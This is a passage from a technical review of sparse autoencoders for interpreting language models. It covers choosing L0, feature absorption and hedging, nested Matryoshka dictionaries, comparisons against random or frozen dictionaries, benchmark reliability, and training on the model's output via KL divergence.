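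The test is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. For Gemma's layer 5, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend combining the test with others. The test also depends on the model's own feature directions not being systematically similar. If related features point in similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest average similarity may not be the most accurate.

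Other evidence points to a lower L0. In their absorption study, Chanin and colleagues looked for the single latent that best detected each first letter in Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model. These latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best L0 varied by letter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK latents for GPT-2 became less reproducible as L0 rose from 32 to 80. These studies used different SAEs and measured different things, so they don't refute the estimate of 200, but they give reason to doubt that it is correct for every purpose.

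A trained SAE may not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become more specific while others blended more features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others, since features need not all share one firing threshold. The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. When they gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. The latents were still imperfect because of hedging.

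### When features overlap

The theorem assumes perpendicular features, but in superposition some must overlap. Small overlaps don't change the results much. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, the similarity test still had its minimum near the true L0.

When features overlap more strongly, an SAE can also have the correct directions but assign them the wrong strengths, a problem Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the last two are opposite. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with these three directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, but the strongest feature now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

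Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing. They occur without any penalty on the latents, unlike the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Three features at 120° to one another can lose even more of their strength. When their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE recovers 0.3, 0 and 0, although the squared error is only 0.03.

They prove that these problems disappear when features are so rare that two are almost never present together. In that limit, the correct directions minimise squared error, and they are the only solution if the SAE has exactly as many latents as features. The proof assumes independent features, tied encoder and decoder weights, no offsets, and directions with no positive overlap.

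They also claim that the correct directions minimise the error at any level of sparsity if the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This can't be right in general for polygons when the SAE has spare latents. Four latents, one in each direction along the plane's two axes, reconstruct every activation exactly, including the one where the 120° directions leave an error of 0.03.

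Part of the problem is that activations can lose information about the features. The activation is (0.5, 0.2) whether the two opposite features have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0. No method that uses only this activation could distinguish the two cases, and neither could the model's later layers if it were their only input. Squared error doesn't cause this loss of information, but an error of 0 doesn't rule it out.

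To address this, Cui and colleagues give more weight to errors in coordinates that seem to carry fewer features, using variance as a rough guide. On Pythia-160M, the weighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. On synthetic data with frequent features, it recovered the true feature strengths more accurately, with a similar error on the activations. The theoretical case for the weighting is weaker in a residual stream, where individual coordinates may have no meaning.

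### When features are curved

The proofs also assume that each feature has one direction. When a feature is curved, an SAE may divide it among many latents (called tiling), as in the earlier circle example.

Tiling could prevent an SAE from learning other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about where to spend latents:

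total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss on that feature. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, but adding more can keep reducing the loss on a curved feature.

For example, suppose a curved feature is present on every token and its loss with n latents is n^−0.1. Adding a latent to the first 1,000 lowers the average loss by about 0.00005. Suppose the same latent could instead represent an ordinary feature, removing a loss of 1 whenever that feature is present. This would lower the average loss more only if the ordinary feature appears more than once in 20,000 tokens. For rarer features, the loss is lower if the latent is used to tile the curve more finely.

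In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was curved and all the others were ordinary. An SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents represented the curved one.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained small SAEs on points from circles and spheres, adding latents kept reducing the loss. But when the feature's strength also varied, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider this second case more realistic. They also found few nearly identical directions in Gemma Scope SAEs, where fine tiling should produce many.

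Later evidence suggests that some tiling does occur. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days, colours, ages and temperatures along curves or surfaces. Moving an activation along one of these changed the model's answers smoothly. An SAE could represent such a curve with a small, fixed group of latents that always fire together, or divide it among latents that each respond to one part. The SAEs they studied mixed the two, with unnecessarily narrow latents for some parts and redundant latents for others.

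L0 also affected the results on synthetic mixtures of known curved surfaces, where compact groups of latents formed best at an L0 of about 4. At a lower L0, unrelated surfaces shared latents, and at a higher L0, many redundant latents fired on each point.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that low error doesn't guarantee a coherent representation of a curve, but they don't consider the SAEs useless. An accurate reconstruction has to preserve the curve's shape somewhere in the latents, and on the synthetic data they could recover whole surfaces by looking for latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another. By this standard, a latent for "Wednesday" isn't wrong, but it would be a mistake to interpret it without the latents for the other days.

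### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption changes what the SAE has to reconstruct. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) divide the latents into nested groups. Each group, from the smallest up to the full dictionary, must reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions. If a general latent in the smallest group doesn't fire on some tokens because a specialised latent outside the group covers them, the smallest group reconstructs those tokens badly, which increases the loss.

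The two-feature example shows the effect when the first latent forms the small group and the SAE can use up to 1.5 latents per token.

| Dictionary | Error, first latent alone | Error, both latents | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Absorbed: (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hedged: (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85) | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Ordinary squared error can't distinguish the correct dictionary from the absorbed one, since both reach zero error when the two latents are used together. The nested loss is lower for the correct dictionary than for the absorbed one, but it is lowest for the hedged dictionary, because the small group is itself an SAE with too few latents.

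On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents in five nested sizes and compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary one. Representing each letter took an average of three latents in the ordinary SAE and one in the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating concepts, and most of their scores held steady or improved with wider dictionaries, while those of other designs often got worse.

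Training took about 50% longer, and explained variance fell from 72% to 70%. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore have favoured the SAE with nearly ten times as much absorption. The model's predictions worsened less than the drop in explained variance might suggest, since at higher L0, splicing in either kind of SAE gave a similar cross-entropy loss.

To reduce the hedging, Chanin and colleagues give the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In the two-feature example, weighting the first latent's error by 0.25 brings the correct dictionary's loss to about 0.13 and the hedged one's to 0.19. A dictionary tilted slightly towards f₂ would still have a lower loss, about 0.10, so the weighting reduces hedging but doesn't eliminate it. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka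 SAEs, but heavier weights on the small groups did better on one test of concept removal, a result they could not explain. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

Nesting also leaves redundant latents, and it doesn't ensure that different runs find the same ones. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to extract a reusable core. After each training run on Gemma-2-2B, they kept the latents that most affected the model's next-token loss, froze their encoder directions, and retrained everything else. They ran seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. SAEs built around this core improved on several benchmark scores. The result shows that these latents remain useful when the rest of the SAE changes, but because their encoder directions stayed frozen between rounds, it doesn't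 show that an independent run would find them.

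## Can reconstruction tell a trained dictionary from a random one?

The correct dictionary for a real language model is unknown, but a trained dictionary can be compared with one whose directions are chosen at random. If random directions reconstruct activations almost as well as learned ones, a low error is weak evidence that training has found anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on synthetic data.

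### Good reconstruction with few features found

Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic activations with 100 coordinates and 3,200 ground-truth features with random directions. The features occurred independently, with 20 present on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present.

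When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK allows fewer other solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents on every input.

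A rough calculation shows that a dictionary of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions doesn't have to resemble the true one to reconstruct activations well. Among that many random directions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 11% of its squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time with the direction closest to what is left, would leave about 10% of the original squared length. An SAE's one-step encoder chooses directions less well than this procedure does.

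In a second dataset, the most common features appeared on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Those percentages count every feature equally, but squared error counts a feature roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarest half with almost no increase in squared error. The result with equal frequencies is more damaging, because the SAEs missed features that counted as much as any others.

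The data were unusually crowded, though. Suppose 20 features are present at a strength of about 1, and an encoder measures the activation along the direction of an absent feature. Random overlap with the 20 gives a reading of typical size √(20/100), or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would give readings above 1, so a one-step encoder often can't identify which features are present. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since the features in their data were independent. Correlations between features probably would make the task harder, but a real model's activations have more dimensions, which may reduce this overlap.

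### Partly random SAEs on a real model

For the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens and compared them with three baselines that each prevent part of the SAE from learning:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and offsets train.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire.
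- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The table gives averages over three runs for JumpReLU SAEs at an L0 of 160. The probing test measures how accurately a simple classifier detects a known concept from one or five latents. The editing test, called RAVEL, measures how well changing latents can alter one attribute, such as a city's country, without altering others.

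| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 latents from each SAE and then use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. With BatchTopK, the predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents above 70% accuracy.

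They overstate the reconstruction result when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on all four kinds of test. The frozen SAEs left nearly three times as much variance unexplained as the trained one. Even the soft-frozen SAE explained six percentage points less variance than the trained one, three times the gap between the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs in the previous section. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline.

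The other tests distinguished trained SAEs from random ones less reliably. The trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per SAE, a difference that isn't significant could still be real. In the other two layers, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on the editing test, so it barely distinguished them.

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The summary of the BatchTopK results uses different baselines for probing and editing. For probing it uses the frozen decoder, which scored 0.69 against the trained SAE's 0.72, and for editing it uses the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.73 against 0.72. The frozen decoder scored only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.66 on probing.

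### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen SAE gives the most striking results, so much depends on how random it is. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37°. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature's direction at right angles to it. Training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with f. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent at 0.6 has learned a great deal about the feature. In the absorption study described earlier, the main latent for "starts with S" had a cosine of only about 0.6 with the classifier's direction.

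Several such latents together can represent a feature better than one. If four of them tilt towards f from starting directions at right angles to one another, their sum is 2.4f plus 0.8 times the sum of the four starting directions. The random parts have a combined length of only 1.6, so the sum of the latents has a cosine of 0.83 with f.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed 37° of any starting direction is below one in 10³¹⁵. A latent therefore can't point exactly along the feature, but it can still turn partway towards it, so the latents aren't random. The closest of the 73,728 starting directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, and training within the 37° limit could raise that to about 0.67.

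They also tightened the constraint, using BatchTopK:

| Required cosine with the start | Largest allowed turn | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | Any | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Letting each direction turn by just 18° closed more than 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained SAE. Because these small learned adjustments account for most of the gain, the soft-frozen SAE is better described as partly trained than random.

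The experiment still counts against treating a low error as proof of feature recovery. A soft-frozen latent can't have a cosine similarity much above 0.67 with a typical feature, yet the SAE explains 79% of the variance. Ordinary training may not move the decoder directions much further. After 10% of training, a normal JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs reach a low error mainly through small adjustments like these, but say they have not confirmed the mechanism.

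They describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. In their view, clearly beating the baselines would be stronger evidence that a design has learned real features.

### The part of the SAE that each test uses

A frozen decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn, and some tests depend only on the encoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) showed the second point by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same tokens but added the wrong direction. He also built an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold to give nearly the same L0, about 125.

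| Test | Trained | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the probing or interpretability scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can therefore score well on these tests if its encoder has learned useful firing patterns. The editing score collapsed because editing also requires the right decoder directions.

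The fully random SAE did clearly worse on every test, so training does affect the scores. But its probing accuracy was still 0.744, which could look like modest success without a baseline. This is likely because, as Korznikov and colleagues explain, some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the test uses labelled examples to pick the best ones.

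A dictionary can reach high probing accuracy without being trained to reconstruct activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary taken from Gemma 3-4B's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activation into a score for each token. This dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. It isn't random, though, because the language model learned the matrix.

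### Does better reconstruction predict better task scores?

*SAEBench* tested the usual assumption that, at the same L0, an SAE with lower error is more useful. It covered more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. It measured how well the SAEs preserved the model's predictions at each L0, then compared the designs on interpretability, probing, absorption, editing and several tests of removing concepts.

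The results partly support the assumption. ReLU SAEs preserved predictions worst and also did worst on absorption, editing and two tests of separating concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, the main exception, preserved predictions less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on most task measures at an L0 of 40 to 200. Above 200, their advantage often disappeared, and ReLU SAEs came first on one-latent probing despite their poor reconstruction. Karvonen and the other developers of SAEBench call the curve of fidelity against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

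Some of the mismatch could come from the task scores, which are also imperfect. Chanin found that scores on SCR and TPP, the two tests of separating concepts, got worse as SAEs trained when the tests removed 500 latents at a time. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the test's usual setting. Matryoshka's lead on these two tests is therefore weak evidence in its favor, but it also led on absorption, probing and editing.

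Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. No task score separated SAEs as steadily during training as squared error did. That makes squared error attractive for choosing between similar designs, but a very consistent measure can still rank the wrong SAE first.

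### When the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids noisy task scores by using synthetic activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features vary in frequency, some occur together, and many form hierarchies like "dog" and "poodle". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

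Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed poorly. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before looking for the next. This method is stronger than a one-step encoder and explained the most variance of any design, but its latents matched the true features poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the features overlap more. As expected, the other designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its latents matched the features less well. After Matching Pursuit subtracts the obvious features, there is always a remainder, and a latent for an absent feature can overlap with it by chance. Using that latent lowers the error but falsely marks the feature as present. This supports Bricken and colleagues' early decision to keep the encoder simple, though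 they made it for a different reason.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent's firing matched the presence of its closest feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did. Every feature in these data has a single direction, so curved features can't explain the gap.

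Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs of four designs on the same benchmark and found a closer link between reconstruction and recovery. At an L0 of 20, TopK did best on both, followed by JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. TopK explained 90% of the variance and its latents had an average cosine of 0.64 with the features, compared with 77% and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but the two teams trained their SAEs differently and used different measures of recovery, so the disagreement probably isn't due to design alone.

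A smaller experiment shows that lower error can come with worse feature recovery when sparsity changes. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. Raising the number of active latents in a TopK SAE from 4 to 13 cut the error by a factor of 34, but the share of features recovered fell from 100% to 11%. This comparison doesn't hold L0 fixed, and 13 active latents was far too many for these data.

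At similar L0, the TopK SAE had lower error than the L1 SAE, but lower error did not always come with good feature recovery. With about four active latents, TopK recovered 100% of the features and L1 recovered 77%. With 13 to 15, TopK's error was a tenth of L1's, but neither recovered more than about 15% of the features.

Bal also found that a latent can point in a feature's direction without detecting the feature. Even in a good SAE, two of the 22 features had a closely matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. Tests that compare only decoder directions, like Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, would count these features as recovered.

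### SAEs trained on random language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) covers Pythia models of many sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, SAEs for the randomised models had reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those for the trained models.

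A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but it still receives real text, and different tokens produce different activations. A latent that fires on "Tuesday" would therefore be easy to describe whether the transformer is trained or random. The SAE may even represent the random model's activations accurately.

The result undermines claims about what the model has learned that are based on a good score. Bricken and colleagues worried that latents might reflect the text more than the network, and a random network is an extreme case of this. Comparing squared errors can't show which of the two the latents reflect, because the error depends only on how compressible the activations are, whether training or the input text made them so.

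### Cases where the trained dictionary clearly wins

Outside language models, a trained dictionary has reconstructed its inputs better than a frozen random one by a much wider margin. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the vectors that two satellite-imagery models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, produce for each 10-metre square of land. With 1,024 latents and 16 active at a time, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for an SAE with a frozen random decoder. For Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%.

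Reconstruction easily distinguishes learned directions from random ones here. But the frozen dictionary still explained 78% of AlphaEarth's variance, more than the 70% explained by the first 16 principal components. The principal components are fitted to the data but are the same for every square, while the SAE can use a different 16 of its random directions for each square.

The measure of interpretability, however, showed no advantage for training. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 20 kinds of land, such as water or cropland, each latent could detect. By this count, 88% of the trained Matryoshka latents were linked to at most one kind, compared with 89% for the frozen SAE. The trained SAE's high score is therefore weak evidence that each of its latents has a single meaning.

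Sparsity alone explains the result. A latent counted as a detector only if it fired on at least 30% of the squares of some kind (or of all the other squares), but on average a latent fired on only 1.6% of all squares. Most latents, including 80% of the Matryoshka ones, therefore detected nothing, yet they still counted as linked to "at most one" kind of land.

Learned latents can also outperform random ones on a practical task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses the latents of a language-model SAE to match entries across different collections, including biomedical ones, and gives rare latents more weight. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so it is 1 if the correct match always comes first. On three biomedical tests, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than a random encoder with the same number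 of latents and the same weighting. The random encoder also scored lower than the original activations.

The random encoder used a single threshold for all its latents, while the trained SAE had a separate one for each. In the random encoder, 11% of the latents never fired on the sample used to set the threshold. These differences could explain some of the gap, but the result still shows that a random code with roughly the right sparsity can't do everything a trained one can.

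## What changes when the loss looks beyond the activation?

Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to include the model's later layers, which squared error ignores, in the loss. Most of these methods reduce the damage from splicing the autoencoder's reconstruction into the model, but they have improved feature recovery much less.

### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the squared error on the activation altogether. In its place they penalise the KL divergence between the spliced model's predictions and the original ones, and they keep the usual L1 penalty:

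loss = KL + φ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The language model's weights stay frozen, but the gradient passes back through its later layers to the SAE. An error therefore raises the loss only to the extent that it changes the model's predictions. In the singular–plural example, this loss would train the SAE to recover the small coordinate that later layers use, and would not penalize errors in the large, unused one.

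A low KL also limits how far the predictions can move. *FACE* (2025) adds a KL term to a method for extracting concepts from an image classifier's activations, and justifies it with Pinsker's inequality, under which the total probability shifted between outcomes is at most √(KL/2). If the KL is 0.02, at most 0.1 of the probability has moved. A low squared error gives such a limit only if one also knows how strongly the later layers can amplify an error.

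Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small's residual stream, using about 410 million tokens. At the same L0, the increase in the model's cross-entropy from SAEs trained on KL was less than 45% of the increase from those trained on squared error. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts. The loss for the SAE in the last row includes an extra term for later layers, explained below.

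| Trained on | L0 | Latents that ever fire | Cross-entropy increase | Length of reconstruction relative to activation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 | 4 h 45 min |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 | 11 h 20 min |
| KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 11 h 24 min |

The SAE trained on KL needed fewer than half as many active latents as the one trained on squared error. More compute doesn't seem to close the gap, since neither doubling the training data nor enlarging the dictionary by two-thirds noticeably helped the SAEs trained on squared error.

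Braun and colleagues report that training on KL took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training on MSE. The ratio was highest for the earliest layer, where the most layers remain to be run. They trained one SAE at a time, but the ratio grows when several SAEs can share activations. Karvonen puts it at up to 48 times the language-model compute.

### Another route to the same answer

A spliced model can make the same predictions as the original model through a different computation. Suppose a later layer chooses between "is" and "are" by adding the second and third coordinates of an activation. In real activations, the second is 1 or −1 and the third is always 0. An SAE could output 0 for the second coordinate and put the 1 or −1 in the third. The predictions wouldn't change, so the KL would be zero, but the SAE would describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

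Braun and colleagues anticipated this problem and checked for it by comparing the original and spliced models' activations at every later layer. The squared distances were much larger with the SAE trained on KL alone than with the SAE trained on squared error, even though both SAEs degraded the predictions about equally.

Part of the difference is length. Apart from the first token in each passage, the KL-trained SAE's reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the activations. Rescaling partly compensates for this, because each layer of GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before using it. But each layer then adds its output to a stream that is too short, so the output has a larger relative effect. A vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 100 by a tenth, but it changes a reconstruction of length 31 by about a third. Correcting for length made the later activations look much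 more alike, but the order of the three SAEs stayed the same.

To keep the spliced model closer to its usual route, Braun and colleagues added the squared error at the later layers:

loss = KL + φ(z₁ + z₂ + …) + (β ÷ m)(‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the original activations at the layers after the SAE, x̂₁, x̂₂ and so on are the spliced model's activations there, and m is the number of layers that remain. The loss has no such term for the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can leave out anything that has no effect on later layers. With this loss, the errors in the last few layers were almost the same as with ordinary training, and the SAE kept most of the reduction in active latents. But the added term is still a squared error, so it again gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may bring back some latents that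 matter little to the predictions.

The extra term also made the latents more reproducible. Two SAEs trained on KL alone from different random seeds learned quite different directions, while two that were also trained to match later layers learned directions about as similar as those of two SAEs trained on squared error. This makes sense because KL alone allows more solutions. Any SAE with zero squared error also has zero KL, but many SAEs with zero KL have a large squared error.

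Training on squared error can devote hundreds of latents to a quantity whose exact value hardly affects the model's predictions. When Braun and colleagues mapped the decoder directions for layer 10, they found a region with 593 latents from the SAE trained on squared error and only 2 from the SAE trained on KL and later-layer error. The 593 latents all pointed partly away from the first principal component, the direction that dominates squared error in many models. The second SAE reproduced that component well for the first token of a passage but poorly for the others. To check whether this mattered, the team replaced the component's value on the other tokens with its value from a different text. The resulting KL was only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 components.

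The latents of SAEs trained to match KL and later layers were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. At a similar L0, the two kinds showed no difference in an automated test. When they worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts, the SAEs trained to match KL and later layers scored higher in two of the three layers. They also seemed to split features less. For the word "by", the ordinary SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by" and "stop by", while the other SAE's latents responded to the word in a wide range of contexts.

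Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 small's activations along inactive latents from three kinds of SAE. At an L0 of about 30, the latents trained on KL alone had the least effect, although one would expect training on the model's output to give them more influence over it. Latents trained to match later layers as well had less effect than ordinary latents for small pushes, but the difference shrank for larger ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that training on KL spreads the latents' directions more evenly through activation space, including parts that the model hardly uses. They also note that comparing at equal L0 may be unfair, since the KL-trained SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at that L0.

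### A short stage at the end

Most of the gain doesn't require training through the output from the start. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. The loss in this final stage is

loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ KL

The weight α is recomputed for every batch. If the squared error is 2 and the KL is 0.01, α is 200, so both terms equal 2 and so does the total. Training has to treat α as a constant when computing gradients, or the KL would cancel out. Because the total stays the same size as the original squared error, researchers can keep roughly the same sparsity penalty. A fixed weight would need retuning, because the ratio of squared error to KL ranged from about 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations. In one experiment, *ScopeSAE* uses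 a fixed weight of 0.1 and trains only the decoder, so the same latents keep firing on the same tokens.

The short fine-tuning stage closed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the spliced and original models, so a splice that had raised the loss by 0.10 would now raise it by 0.05 to 0.08. On Gemma-2-2B, adding this stage matched or beat training on both terms throughout when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active. With 20 active it did worse, apparently because it needed more tokens to converge. With 160, squared error alone did about as well as using both terms from the start. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the same kind of fine-tuning can improve transcoders when they replace parts of a model.

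Keeping squared error in the final stage did not worsen cross-entropy. Training on KL alone gave almost the same cross-entropy but a much worse squared error.

Benchmark scores changed less consistently. Fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at detecting known concepts from a few latents and at changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others, but lowered their scores on SCR and TPP, the two tests of how well an SAE separates concepts. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and nearly the opposite. Their scores rose on SCR and TPP but fell on attribute editing and on removing knowledge from the model. Chanin found SCR and TPP unreliable, so the clearest benefit is for ReLU SAEs. They may have had more to gain because they reconstruct worse to begin with and their L1 penalty shrinks latent activations.

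SAEs trained on both terms throughout had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned SAEs but scored noticeably lower on editing, absorption, SCR and TPP. Karvonen suggests that the cause may be unshuffled activations, since neighbouring tokens are correlated. That can't easily explain the whole difference, because the SAEs trained on squared error in this experiment were trained on text in the same order. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning, which should dilute the correlation, also made little difference. Karvonen also raises the possibility, which nobody has tested, that the end-to-end SAEs are closer to what the model computes and that the benchmarks give higher scores to latents that people find easy to name.

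### What an easy correction implies

Karvonen also tried making the correction with far fewer parameters, using a low-rank adapter, which changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a decoder with 65,536 latents and 2,304 coordinates, a rank-2 adapter has about 136,000 parameters, compared with the decoder's 151 million. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights still gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning.

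A rank-2 change can move every decoder direction, but only within the same plane, so it can't repair thousands of latents individually. Much of the correctable damage therefore seems to come from an error that many latents share. Other small corrections support this conclusion. A low-rank linear map or a small neural network placed after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit. Adding either one to a fine-tuned SAE gained almost nothing, so it was probably correcting the same error as the fine-tuning.

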